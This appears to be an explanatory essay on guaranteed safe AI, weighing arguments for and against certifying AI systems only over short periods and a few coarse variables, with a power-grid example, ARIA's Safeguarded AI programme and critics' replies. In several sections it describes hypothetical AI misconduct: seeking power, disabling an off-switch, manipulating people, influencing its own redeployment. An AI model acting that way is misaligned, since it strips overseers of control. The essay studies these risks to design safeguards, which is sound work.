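# Restricting Verified AI Safety Guarantees to Short Periods and Coarse Variables

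## Safety guarantees for AI and what it means to restrict them

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that the system will stay within stated limits, together with evidence that outsiders can check. Regulators require something similar for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. AI developers mostly rely on testing instead. They try out a model before release and ask skilled users to provoke bad behaviour from it, a practice called red-teaming.

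Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposed designs that add a mathematical check to an AI system. The system's output can affect the world only after a verifier has shown that it meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family and defined it in general terms in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

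No model can track every effect of an output forever, so every guarantee of this kind has limits. Some proponents would set these limits deliberately, certifying only what happens to a few large-scale quantities within a fixed period.

### The three components

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find faults but cannot bound the faults it misses. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Even a good test record depends on conditions staying the same. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only on roads like those in the test. Other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the estimate would then no longer apply. Engineers need a model of the new conditions to reason about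 them.

Suppose, for example, that an AI system helps run an electricity grid. Every minute, it proposes how much power each station should generate and how much each battery should store or release. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its standard value, 50 hertz in Europe, and if it falls far enough, protective equipment starts to disconnect customers. Lines that carry too much current overheat and go out of service.

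The details of this example are invented, but the application is a real candidate. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), listed real-time power dispatch among the uses to explore. The programme's revised thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), puts cybersecurity first and keeps energy dispatch on the list. ARIA also funds a power-systems project at Oxford. *ARIA SAGEflex* (PSAL Oxford) lists the project's aims, which begin with a graded set of test problems and end with a verifier-gated workflow.

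The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect their surroundings. For the grid, it takes the present state of the network and a proposed dispatch, and returns what may happen next. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. For example, it may require that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz and that no line carries more than its rated load. The verifier uses the model to check whether the proposal meets the specification. It can also check the whole policy, which is the rule the AI system uses to choose its proposals. If the check succeeds, the verifier issues a certificate, such as a proof, which a much simpler program can check again. A few hundred lines of code are enough for a proof checker, so people can trust a proof even if they could not have followed the verifier's search for it.

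Definition 3.1 of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts these parts together. An AI system is guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier, on these conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier delivers a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows.
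- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification and, where feasible, allows for more than can really happen.

The phrase "with respect to the world model" matters most. In the formal definition, a specification is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The real grid is not an input, so a proof can be flawless while the grid fails for a reason that the model leaves out. Similarly, attackers have broken some formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware.

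A model can predict well and still be unfit for this use. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, describes a model that has learned that poor visibility goes with more collisions. A safety claim depends on how the risk changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, which can't be determined from the correlation alone. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about world models in general that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This reply is fair when world models are compared with testing, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

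The definition also allows restricted guarantees. The model has to cover only the effects relevant to the specification, so a narrower specification can work with a smaller model.

### The restricted guarantee as a formula

Put as a formula, a restricted guarantee has this form:

for every model m in M:  Pₘ( h(xₜ) ∈ S for every t = 0, 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here xₜ is the full state of the world at step t while the AI system is acting, and h is a map that keeps only the chosen observables. S is the safe region, T is the length of the certified period, and δ is the accepted probability of a violation. For the grid, h keeps the frequency and the load on each line, S contains the acceptable values of both, and T is one hour, or 60 one-minute steps. A designer might set δ at one in a million.

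The probability applies to the whole hour. A guarantee that the grid is safe with probability 1 − δ at each minute would be weaker, because the failures could fall in different minutes and add up to a risk of nearly 60δ over the hour.

Control engineers routinely use simpler versions of this formula. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) defines a system as safe over a finite period if every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays there until time T. This definition involves no probabilities and no choice of observables.

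The words "for every model m" cover ignorance that is hard to express as probabilities. Past data may justify a probability distribution for demand at six in the evening, but nobody has a comparable distribution for how a control-room operator will react to an unfamiliar alarm. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is represented by a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached, so a guarantee must hold for all of them. Dalrymple's basic reason for including it is that not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure. For human behaviour, the world model could contain a set of ways each person might act, and the verifier would have to confirm that the specification holds for every one.

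A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent picks actions and fixed probabilities determine the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys a version for modellers who don't know the probabilities but do know a set that contains them. In one of its small examples, a probability may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The analysis treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the worst probabilities the set allows. The guarantee is whatever the agent can secure against that opponent. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) computes guarantees this way, with nature free to choose again at every step. The set has to be chosen with some care, because if it is very wide, nature can always choose probabilities that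 lead to disaster, and no policy can be guaranteed safe.

### Limits on time and on detail

Setting T to infinity makes this a different kind of problem. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems with continuous dynamics and independent random disturbances of limited size. They prove that such a system has a positive chance of staying in a bounded safe region forever, from at least one starting state, only if the region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, whatever disturbances occur within their range.

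A guarantee that a system will stay safe for a finite period can be true even if the system has no way to stay safe indefinitely. For example, a power grid that relies on batteries with two hours of charge cannot hold its frequency forever if nothing will recharge them, but it may be nearly certain to hold it for one hour.

Finite guarantees also weaken as T grows. A common technique gives every state a nonnegative danger score that is at least 1 in unsafe states. If the score starts at b and its expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most b + cT. With b at 0.01 and c at 0.0001, the bound is 1.6% for 60 steps. At 9,900 steps it reaches 100% and is no longer informative. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) points out that letting the score rise makes the conditions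 less demanding but limits the guarantee to a finite period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers could deploy a system for such a period and, at the end, shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period also makes verification more tractable.

The map h limits the guarantee's detail much as T limits its duration, because the guarantee does not constrain anything that h discards. In the grid example, h discards the wear on transformers and switches, as well as the skills of the human operators, who get less practice as the AI system takes over their work. These are omitted variables, meaning that the AI system can affect them and they matter to people, but the specification leaves them out.

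Leaving a variable out of the specification is different from leaving it out of the model. If the specification omits wear, the AI system can ruin a transformer over some months without violating it. If the model also omits wear, the frequency guarantee itself is in doubt, because a worn transformer can fail within the hour and lower the frequency. Definition 3.1 allows the narrower specification. It allows the smaller model only if wear does not affect frequency or line loads during the hour, or if the model already assumes enough sudden equipment failures to cover worn equipment.

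Designers still have a strong reason to drop variables. A standard method divides the range of each variable into cells and treats every combination of cells as one state. With ten cells per variable, four variables give ten thousand states and forty variables give 10^40. Nazeri and colleagues estimated each variable's movement separately, which cut memory use by a factor of up to 23 and raised some certified probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. However, the most complex of their five test systems, a planar robot, had only four state variables, while a national grid has thousands of lines.

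### Accurate without being exact

A model with fewer variables is not for that reason a wrong model. A sound abstraction is a simplified model whose allowed behaviours include everything the detailed system can do. Let F(x) be the set of states to which the detailed system can move from state x, let a be the map from detailed states to simplified ones, and let G give the moves that the simplified model allows. The abstraction is sound when

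a(F(x)) ⊆ G(a(x)) for every detailed state x.

The condition requires that simplifying the state after a real step always gives one of the states that the simplified model allows from the simplified starting point. For systems with probabilities, Dalrymple and colleagues write this as f∘a ⪯ a∘g, where f is the detailed dynamics, g is the simplified dynamics, and a is the simplification. Each side reads from left to right, and ⪯ means roughly "lies within".

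Suppose the real frequency ten minutes from now will be 49.93 hertz. A model that predicts exactly 50.00 is wrong, but a less precise model that gives a range from 49.8 to 50.2 is right, and its range is narrow enough to prove that the frequency will be above 49.5. The less precise model needs only a limit on how much all the kettles in the country together can change demand, not a record of each one.

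*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build an abstraction of this sort. The method divides a continuous state space into finitely many regions and treats each region as one state. Each move between regions gets an interval of probabilities wide enough to cover the differences lost in the simplification, and any region that touches the unsafe set counts as unsafe. A theorem then guarantees that the worst-case probability of success in the simplified model is a lower bound on the probability in the original system. Because the intervals are estimated from samples, the bound holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence, not with certainty.

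A sound verifier can be too cautious. If the ranges are too wide, they include disasters that could not happen, and the verifier rejects safe dispatches. Long periods make this worse, because bounds that add up approximation errors over time can become very conservative.

Sound abstractions are also hard to obtain outside engineered systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among its research directions but notes that they remain challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic and cites research in which agents learn world models with a measurable abstraction error. The guarantee still has to account for that error.

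### How model errors add up over time

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how model errors weaken a guarantee. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof applies as long as the model is right, so the policy is safe for n steps with at least that probability.

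When ε is 0.001, this gives about 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and almost 0% for 10,000. The table also shows the corresponding times for a model with one-minute steps, and the figures for a model a hundred times more reliable.

| Steps | Time covered | Bound with ε = 0.001 | Bound with ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 hour | 94% | 99.94% |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | 37% | 99% |
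| 10,000 | about a week | 0.005% | 90% |

No grid operator would accept a 94% guarantee of safety for an hour. Raising it to 99.99% would require the model to be wrong at most about once in 600,000 steps, and extending that 99.99% guarantee to a year would require at most about one error in five billion steps.

These numbers are lower bounds, so a low one reflects ignorance and doesn't predict blackouts. If the model is wrong, the proof no longer applies, but the grid may still be safe. Any steady rate of error produces the decay, which doesn't depend on chaos, the rapid growth of small differences in some physical systems.

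The multiplication is valid only if ε limits the chance of error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability of no error over n steps is at least 1 − nε, a weaker bound that falls to zero at 1,000 steps when ε is 0.001. ε is also unlikely to stay constant. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, because powerful AI tends to create situations without precedent. An error rate that engineers measure today may therefore be too optimistic within months. A shorter certified period leaves fewer steps at which the model can fail, though it does not lower ε.

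A good model might predict a power grid's frequency and line loads over an hour accurately enough to support a strong guarantee. Equipment wear over years is much harder to predict, and the gradual loss of operators' skills is harder still. Every hourly certificate could be valid while transformers wear out and operators lose so much practice that they may be unable to take back control when they need to. Should designers accept guarantees limited in this way, and what is lost if they do?

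## The view that short periods and chosen variables are the right things to certify

Supporters of restricted guarantees think designers should accept them because nobody knows how to write down everything that people value, or how to predict an action's effects for all time. A specification that covers a few well-understood quantities for a limited period requires neither. The argument goes back to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple published under the online name davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture* proposed separating the building of a world model from planning and from acting, with a verifier checking each policy before use. Dalrymple now regards that draft as largely outdated by the ARIA thesis, but the draft gives fuller reasons for the limits.

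### Absence of catastrophe in place of human values

Dalrymple's proposal is to keep a very capable AI system contained and use it only to produce plans for bounded tasks over finite periods. The specification for these plans describes the absence of catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited jobs such as supplying clean water, rather than a good future. Dalrymple expected this to give people time to work on the harder problem of specifying human values, with less risk of disaster in the meantime.

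The plan rests on davidad's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. A trajectory is the course of events in the world model from the start of a period to its end. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of features they understand, defined on finite trajectories, such that humanity very probably survives if every feature stays near zero. It must also be feasible to keep them there with technology within scientific reach. In the formula for a restricted guarantee, these features would serve as the observables that h keeps, and values near zero would form the safe region S.

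In answer to a reader's question, davidad described a formal property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as everyone keeping access to the resources needed for their previous standard of living. He compared it to law, which societies have used to reduce serious harm by clearly prohibiting acts that are definitely bad, without first agreeing on a complete account of what is good. The comparison is imperfect because courts can reinterpret a law when someone finds a way around it, while a verifier applies the specification exactly as written.

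Catastrophe is hard to specify too, as Dalrymple acknowledged. Someone has to connect a word like "famine" to the physical processes in the model. The specification can be stricter than necessary, though, which makes the task easier. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, gives a biological example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Predicting exactly how ill a virus will make someone would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. To guarantee that the virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to check that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss toxins, which do harm without infecting anyone and would need their own specification.

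### Renewing the certificate

A certificate that expires has to be renewed or replaced. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system should stop by default unless it passes verification again, so nobody has to notice a problem before it stops. Some systems cannot stop safely, however. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, for example, so a trustworthy backup has to be ready to take over.

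Critics have objected that trustworthy guarantees would cover periods too short to be practical. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that even short guarantees "could go a long way", partly because designers can renew them and partly because of backup controllers. A shorter period makes each policy easier to verify but leaves less time to verify the next one. An electricity grid with hourly certificates needs 8,760 of them a year, and the verifier has to finish each one before the previous one expires. Ammann expects the right balance to vary with the context.

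Each renewal can use new information. At the start of each hour, the verifier can work from the frequency and line loads that instruments have just measured. A verifier certifying a whole month in advance would need to allow for every state the grid might have reached by the last week. Engineers can also correct the world model between periods if the grid has behaved in ways the model ruled out.

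Risk still accumulates when certificates are renewed. If each certificate allows a violation with probability δ, N certificates allow a total risk of up to Nδ. With δ at one in a million, a year of hourly certificates allows a total risk of almost 0.9%. Bringing the annual figure down to 0.1% would require a δ of about one in nine million for each hourly certificate, or about one in 365,000 for each daily one, which is the same risk per hour. Shortening the period therefore holds the AI system to the same standard, but lets the verifier meet that standard with fresh measurements and refuse to continue when it can't.

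Dalrymple's architecture applies renewal at two levels. A top-level agent makes broad plans and runs for a limited time, which Dalrymple put on the order of days. Human operators then decide whether to redeploy it. The top-level agent hands most tasks to narrower agents with much shorter time limits and automatically decides whether to redeploy each one. On a power grid, the top-level agent might plan reserves and maintenance for the next three days while a narrower agent controls one group of batteries for a minute.

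This division keeps the number of human decisions manageable. It also means that people review the top-level agent only every few days. Between reviews, an error in its judgement can spread to many short-lived agents. The verifier would have to catch such errors, since no person would see them in time.

Between periods, people can revise the specification, correct the model or decide not to continue. Dalrymple preferred a shutdown timer to a shutdown button for this reason, on the condition that the specification was good enough to leave most people physically and mentally able to decide whether to continue. Training must also not reward an agent for what happens after its period ends, or the agent may learn to influence the decision about its own redeployment.

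Dalrymple's time limits for the top-level policy vary from days to decades. In the original plan, he suggested that the coalition behind the project might set the limit at some number of decades, to balance the danger of lock-in (arrangements that later generations could not undo) against the time needed to solve a more ambitious form of AI alignment. Certifying such a policy for its whole run would bring back most of the difficulties of long-range prediction, so the arguments for short certificates support a limit of days much better than one of decades.

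### Tasks that an AI system can finish

A short certified period limits what the verifier has to check, but the AI system can still plan further ahead, so proponents also want to restrict the horizon of its objective. Eric Drexler makes a similar proposal in *The Open Agency Model*. He contrasts groups of AI components that carry out bounded tasks under limits of time and budget with agents whose open-ended goals may lead them to plan secretly for power.

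Dalrymple and colleagues also require that the specification be possible to satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". An instruction to keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz for the next hour meets this requirement, because no further effort can improve the result once the frequency is certain to stay in that range. An instruction to deliver as much electricity as possible does not, because the system could always deliver a little more.

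Success is never quite certain in practice, so a system that maximises its probability of success can almost always raise it slightly, for example by acquiring spare generators or keeping away people who might interfere. Dalrymple therefore proposed capping the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%. A plan that reaches 98% then scores as well as one that reaches 99.9% by taking over the power company. A short time horizon for the objective further reduces the incentive to seek power, because new resources are useful only if they help before the time runs out.

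The cap removes the reward for extra power but does not forbid the system from gaining it. Dalrymple saw that the easiest plan to find might still involve far too much control over things unrelated to the task. He proposed a penalty for any departure from what would have happened without powerful AI. However, the system could reduce this penalty by forcing people to behave as predicted. To prevent this, Dalrymple would place human behaviour under Knightian uncertainty. The model would then allow for so many different human choices that leaving people alone would be the most effective way to keep the departure small.

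This last step is the least developed part of the argument. The penalty needs a measure of how far one course of events departs from another, but almost any useful action by an AI system changes later events in many small ways. A measure that counts all of these changes would block useful work. If it ignores too many of them, it may miss the manipulation that the penalty is meant to prevent. Dalrymple's short statement of the proposal did not settle how to define the measure.

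### What a verifier can decide

Verifying a longer period takes more computation, though how much more depends on the method. For a model with a finite number of states, a standard algorithm works backwards from the end of the period, passing once through all the states for each step, so doubling the period doubles the work. Adding variables increases the work far more, because each new variable multiplies the number of states. Shorter periods help most when the model has continuous quantities, because the ranges that the verifier tracks tend to widen at each step.

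Some questions about unlimited periods have no general method of solution. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proves a result of this kind about corrigibility. A corrigible AI system stays open to correction. It shuts down on request, leaves its off-switch alone, and creates no successors that would do otherwise. Nayebi designed an agent with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi then considers what anyone could guarantee if an attacker had overwritten those objectives.

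Nayebi proves that no algorithm can take an arbitrary agent and environment and always determine whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. An agent could behave perfectly while it runs some program in the background, and disable its off-switch if the program ever stops. Anyone who could tell whether this agent will misbehave could also tell whether the program will stop. Nayebi shows that the result holds even if the verifier can use current proposals for overseeing advanced AI, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a judge.

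There are three ways to respond, according to Nayebi. Developers can restrict themselves to a class of agents for which the question is decidable. They can accept probabilistic guarantees, or they can rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi combines the last two and limits verification to a finite number of steps, H. The safe cases are the pairs of agent A and environment E for which

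P( A violates corrigibility in E within H steps ) = 0.

H can be at most polynomial in the length of the description of A and E and in two privacy settings. Nayebi states that a randomised algorithm can then recognise the safe cases in polynomial time, with a small chance of error. A developer could also prove the answer to an auditor without revealing the model's weights or its users' data. The result assumes that a privacy mechanism, which typically adds random noise, answers each statistical query about the agent.

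The requirement of exactly zero probability is hard to accept as written. Suppose an agent guesses a solution to a hard logical puzzle at random and disables its off-switch only if the guess is correct. This agent is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An efficient check for zero probability would therefore solve all such puzzles efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do that, randomised or not. Repeated trials would not help, because they can't reliably distinguish a tiny chance of misbehaviour from none. The result is more plausible as a claim about approximate safety, where the verifier shows that the probability of a violation within H steps is below some threshold that is not extremely small.

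Even on that reading, the two results give limited support to short certificates:

- The undecidability result concerns a method that must work for every possible agent. Engineers can still prove that particular systems are safe forever, for instance with the invariant sets that Wu and colleagues study.
- Both results take a description of the environment as given. If the description is wrong, the answer may be wrong too, however short the period.
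- Corrigibility is not the same as safety. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good on average, and a grid controller that always obeys its off-switch could still cause a blackout before anyone reaches for it.

Nayebi's theorem for the agent as designed, with no attacker, does favour short periods. It bounds the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, given some error in its learned objectives and planning. The theorem's conditions hold only if the agent weights each round less than an eleventh as much as the round before, and the bound then grows more than elevenfold with every round added. If each round has a twelfth of the weight of the one before, the part of the bound that depends on the number of rounds is 13 for two rounds and 22,621 for five, so the bound soon becomes useless unless the errors are tiny. Nayebi does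 not offer the framework as a ready solution for today's language models.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme applied the view

ARIA's programme put similar limits on its choice of problems. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asked for applications that were "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it well enough. The main difficulty should come from the number of parts in the system. Applications also had to be "predictable in principle", meaning "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions".

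Other criteria concerned the value of a demonstration. The problem should exist at a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods, and people should already have some way of handling it, so that researchers could compare results. Doubts about reliability should currently be preventing automation. Large-scale success should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Researchers also needed data free of systematic bias, or a plan for dealing with it.

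Ammann sets much the same boundary in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach suits fields with solid scientific foundations and without dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Averaging makes the total demand of a million households fairly regular, even though each household's demand is not, but it doesn't help predict a single operator's decision. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

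These criteria are sensible for a first demonstration, but they select the problems that are easiest to model well, so success would be weak evidence about harder ones. Dalrymple's list of possible applications did not follow the criteria strictly. It included weather prediction, although weather is the standard example of sensitivity to initial conditions. Forecasters can give useful probabilities for tomorrow's weather, but their forecasts for a particular day next month are hardly better than the seasonal average.

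The 2024 thesis also had a political aim. Dalrymple hoped to persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, an arrangement he called a gatekeeper. He argued from a simplified game theory model that rivals could agree to this, but the safer route would have to reduce the risk from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He once put the chance that his broader plan would work in time at about 30%.

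The programme has since changed course. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple had come to expect frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon, without special training. ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work has gone to verification tools instead. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with secure software, and is due to end in late 2027.

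The new priorities change the role of short certificates. A proof about software, such as the verified firewall that Dalrymple suggested as a first demonstration, can cover every possible run of the program, however long, provided the hardware works as modelled. It does not need the kind of expiry date that suits a grid. For climate, epidemics and other fields with uncertain causes, Ammann now aims to make scientific models easier to audit instead of certifying autonomous control. Verification in these fields may have to test whether models are consistent rather than whether they are correct.

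The programme still includes certified control of physical systems, but Dalrymple's plan assumed that the most capable systems would act only through a gatekeeper. Without the hoped-for agreement, certificates cover only the systems whose operators choose to use them, and other developers can release equally capable agents without one.

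## The view that such guarantees are too short and too narrow to prevent catastrophe

Critics object to restricted guarantees for different reasons. Some doubt that engineers can obtain useful guarantees about the physical world at all, and would rather spend the effort on other safety work. Others do not object to mathematical guarantees but think that preventing a catastrophe requires much longer and broader ones than a verifier can supply.

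### Dickson's case against guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can expect at most guarantees about rough approximations of what an AI system will do in the physical world, over short periods. Software follows rules that programmers wrote down, so a proof can cover everything the rules allow. According to Dickson, nothing like a complete set of rules exists for physics, chemistry or biology.

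Dickson's example is Perseverance, the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. They proved nothing about the landing, or about what a defective transistor might do. Roughly half of all missions to Mars have failed, and in one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

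Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson thinks predicting exactly how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. Even a correct model needs accurate data about the body's initial state, and collecting it in enough detail is a huge task. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people still had to check by hand.

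To prove that a chatbot's answer will not spread misinformation, a modeller would also have to know what the reader will do with it. The reader might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is not even clear whose minds the model should include.

Dickson still expects verification to make cars and drones safer, partly by having their computers produce proofs about approximate models in real time. These proofs would be much like the restricted guarantees that Dalrymple favours. But Dickson objects that they would do little about engineered pathogens or loss of control over AI, the dangers that led people to propose guaranteed safe AI.

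### How far Ammann's replies answer Dickson

Ammann's main reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a model must be sound but need not be exact. This largely answers the objection about starting conditions, because the model only needs a range that contains the true state. Dickson complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention starting conditions only in a footnote and propose no solution, but the footnote does suggest inferring the conditions from data and allowing cautiously for whatever the data leave uncertain.

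The range also has to be narrow enough to prove something. Instruments on a power grid provide narrow ranges every few seconds, but nothing comparable exists for the inside of a human body. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but modeling it as three springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that nobody has certified how inaccurate this model can be. The robot is therefore good evidence that simple models can be useful, but not that engineers can build sound ones.

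Dickson also claims that supporters of guaranteed safe AI want failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that they also accept bounds on a probability and estimates that converge, as Definition 3.1 does. This corrects Dickson's description but does less to address the underlying worry. Dickson points out that a DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is hardly reassuring. A useful bound would have to be far smaller. A converging estimate gives even less assurance because, as Ammann acknowledges, it may at any given moment have missed an entire way of failing.

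Ammann concedes most of the point about human behaviour by excluding chatbots and problems that depend on individual choices from the approach. One reader asked in the comments how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can harm a person's mind, and then limiting how much the AI system may communicate. Nobody knows the right number, and it would also depend on time, since a thousand hostile bits in one minute may do more damage than the same number spread over a year.

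### Hatfield-Dodds on moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the automated software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a model with billions of parameters is far too large for existing verification tools. Ammann largely agrees. Guaranteed safe AI avoids this problem by checking an AI system's outputs against a world model, without analysing the system's internal workings.

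Hatfield-Dodds replies to this design that it has "just moved" the problem. Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a violation to δ whenever the world model is sound, and the chance that the model is unsound during the certified period is η. The chance of a violation in the real world is then at most

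δ + η.

With δ at one in a million and η at 1%, the total is 1.0001%. A better proof could remove only the 0.0001% that δ contributes, so almost all the remaining effort should go into the model.

Good predictions are not enough to make η small. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and traces how errors in observations, memory or predicted dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated. An hourly certificate based on fresh measurements can still rely on an old mistake about how the grid works.

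In the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple calls building a framework for world models "the hard part" and expects existing methods of checking them to scale badly. However, if the bounds are too loose, the verifier rejects the plan, which then never leaves containment. Dalrymple describes this as "a flop rather than a foom", foom being slang for an AI system's runaway growth in power. This holds only if the model is sound but imprecise, because an unsound model can give tight bounds that lead the verifier to approve a dangerous plan.

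Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to do threat modelling directly, by listing what they fear and asking why each thing would or would not happen. This takes less work, and for many AI systems it is probably the better first step. Unlike a list, a verifier can search every path in the model to a given bad outcome, including paths that nobody has thought of. Neither method helps with an outcome that nobody has named. Franco and Gershenson (2026) raise this objection to guaranteed safe AI in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, arguing that it can ensure safety only if people can specify the danger first.

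Narrowing a guarantee can leave the hard judgement outside the proof, as a dispute about DNA synthesisers shows. Hatfield-Dodds understood an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as requiring machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would only have to be provably unable to make any others. Engineers might well achieve that, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe, and the guarantee would depend on its list being right.

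Hatfield-Dodds also commented there that advocates describe the method as suited to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but as necessary for current and near-future AI when they discuss its importance. The two claims often come from different people. Ammann's post partly answers this criticism by arguing that the benefits of many narrow applications could add up. Verified software, hardware and infrastructure would leave a hostile AI system with fewer things to attack, even if nobody could verify that system. This is a good argument for hardening society, but a weaker one for believing that the most capable systems will themselves operate under guarantees.

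Guaranteed safe AI designs often include a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and hands over to a backup when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but also argues, less convincingly, that they would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. In the calculation above, the proof controls δ, while a good monitor can reduce the harm from η.

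Both critics approve of verifying software, which ARIA's revised programme now puts first, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified programs can replace machine learning where it works best. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates the difficulty with a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket and can usually write the method down as a program, but cannot write down how to recognise their own mother. Some useful abilities will therefore remain in systems that nobody can turn into verified code, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks safety researchers will still have to address the risks from those systems.

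### Why preventing catastrophe may require longer guarantees

People who accept formal guarantees can still object to short ones, and they can draw on the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues to do so. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise testing partly because it struggles to support guarantees over long periods, during which conditions drift away from those of the test, and they give this as a reason to use world models. They later suggest deploying systems for limited periods to make the guarantees more reliable, which gives up part of the advantage they had claimed for world models.

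Definition 3.1 contains a similar tension. The world model must cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. Suppose the specification for the grid forbids a blackout during the next hour. Effects in the second hour are then irrelevant, and the model may ignore them. Suppose instead that it forbids any dispatch in the next hour that leads to a blackout at any later time. The AI system still acts for only T steps, but the guarantee becomes

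for every model m in M:  Pₘ( h(xₜ) ∈ S for every t = 0, 1, 2, … ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A designer can therefore limit how long a system acts without limiting how long its effects count. The restricted guarantee does both.

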